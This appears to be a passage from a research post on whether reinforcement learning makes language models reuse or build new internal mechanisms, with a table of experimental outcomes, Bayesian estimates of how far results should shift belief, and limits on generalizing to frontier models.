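| The base dictionary works as well as a fresh one, features keep their old effects, and disabling the base circuit ruins performance | Strong support for reweighting |
| The same, but features have new effects on later layers | Recombination |
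| A fresh dictionary finds features the base one misses, and disabling the base circuit removes part of the performance | Addition |
| A fresh dictionary finds such features, and disabling the base circuit barely matters | Replacement |
| The old circuit is intact and active, but disabling it barely matters | Ambiguous: replacement for this task, or a backup that the base model already had |
| New features appear, but disabling them barely matters | Ambiguous: they may have nothing to do with the task |
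| New features appear only in the weakest models | Addition or replacement in those models, but reuse is likelier in a frontier model |
| New features appear only on chess | RL builds where pretraining left a gap and reuses elsewhere |
| Continued pretraining changes the features just as much | No evidence about RL in particular |
| The random-weights model seems to use base features | The method can't detect new mechanisms, so a finding of reuse means little |

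After reinforcement learning, a model may keep an old circuit but solve the task another way. A study that only looks for base-model features would still find them all and misleadingly report persistence. The circuit may survive because the model still uses it for other text, or because removing it would not have increased the reward.

Researchers could check by disabling the same circuit in the base model. If the base model also works without it, a backup existed before RL, and RL may not have replaced anything. If the base model fails but the RL-trained one doesn't, RL has created or strengthened another route. Tracing that route back through the checkpoints would show whether it uses old components (recombination) or new ones.

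### How far a result should change our minds

For a rough calculation, the four hypotheses can be grouped into two. *Reuse* covers reweighting and recombination, and *construction* covers addition and replacement. Suppose we start at 50% for each. If $E$ is the result of an experiment, then

$$P(\text{reuse} \mid E) = \frac{0.5 \times P(E \mid \text{reuse})}{0.5 \times P(E \mid \text{reuse}) + 0.5 \times P(E \mid \text{construction})}$$

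The probabilities below are illustrative. The 0.8 allows for a one-in-five chance that the method finds new mechanisms when there are none.

| Result | Probability under reuse | Probability under construction | Belief in reuse afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new mechanisms at a ratio of 0.0003 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 62% |
| No new mechanisms at a ratio of 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 89% |
| New mechanisms at a ratio of 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 18% |

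The small run shifts our estimate by only 12 points because construction often predicts the same result. Even 0.5 probably overstates how informative the small run is, since it assumes that new mechanisms would often appear very early. Someone who thinks they form only in long runs should put that figure at about 0.8, and then the small run wouldn't change their estimate. Running many small studies doesn't help much, because they all share this weakness.

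The 89% assumes that the detection method rarely misses new mechanisms. If it misses half of them, the chance of finding none under the construction hypothesis rises from 0.1 to 0.55, and the same result at a ratio of 1 gives only 59%. An expensive run with a poor detector would then provide slightly less evidence than the table lists for the cheap one, so the random-weights control is worth running before the large cells.

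### What would not transfer

Evidence that models reuse pretrained mechanisms would generalize to frontier models better than evidence that they build new ones. If even lightly pretrained models mostly reuse their existing mechanisms at a ratio of 1, stronger models probably will too.

But the argument works only at equal ratios, and a frontier run is larger in absolute terms. The largest cell in the grid uses about $10^{22}$ operations for each stage, while pretraining the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about $10^{24}$. If new mechanisms need a certain number of rollouts or updates to form, a frontier run could reach that number even if no run in the grid does. Comparing cells at a ratio of 1 offers some warning of this, because the amount of RL varies 80-fold between the smallest and largest.

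The tasks differ even more. A 1-billion-parameter model can't operate a computer for hours or manage a large code base, so the grid has to use short problems with checkable answers. If RL builds new mechanisms mainly for long tasks, the experiment won't find them. Shen and colleagues give a similar warning about their chess models, which have a vocabulary of only 81 tokens and need no knowledge of the world. Bansal and colleagues leave open whether their results hold at frontier scale.

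We could allow for this by discounting the result. If a finding of reuse has a 70% chance of carrying over to frontier models, and is otherwise uninformative about them, the 89% becomes $0.7 \times 0.89 + 0.3 \times 0.5$, or about 77%.

Olmo 3.1 Think 32B would help to estimate the discount. Researchers could use the grid to predict how much of the model's activity the base dictionary will fail to reconstruct, publish the prediction, and then measure it. The model had about a hundred times more pretraining compute than the largest cell, so a correct prediction would be good evidence that the trend holds across a large change in scale. This experiment would test only the lower part of the ratio range, because no one has released checkpoints from a model of that size at a ratio of 1.
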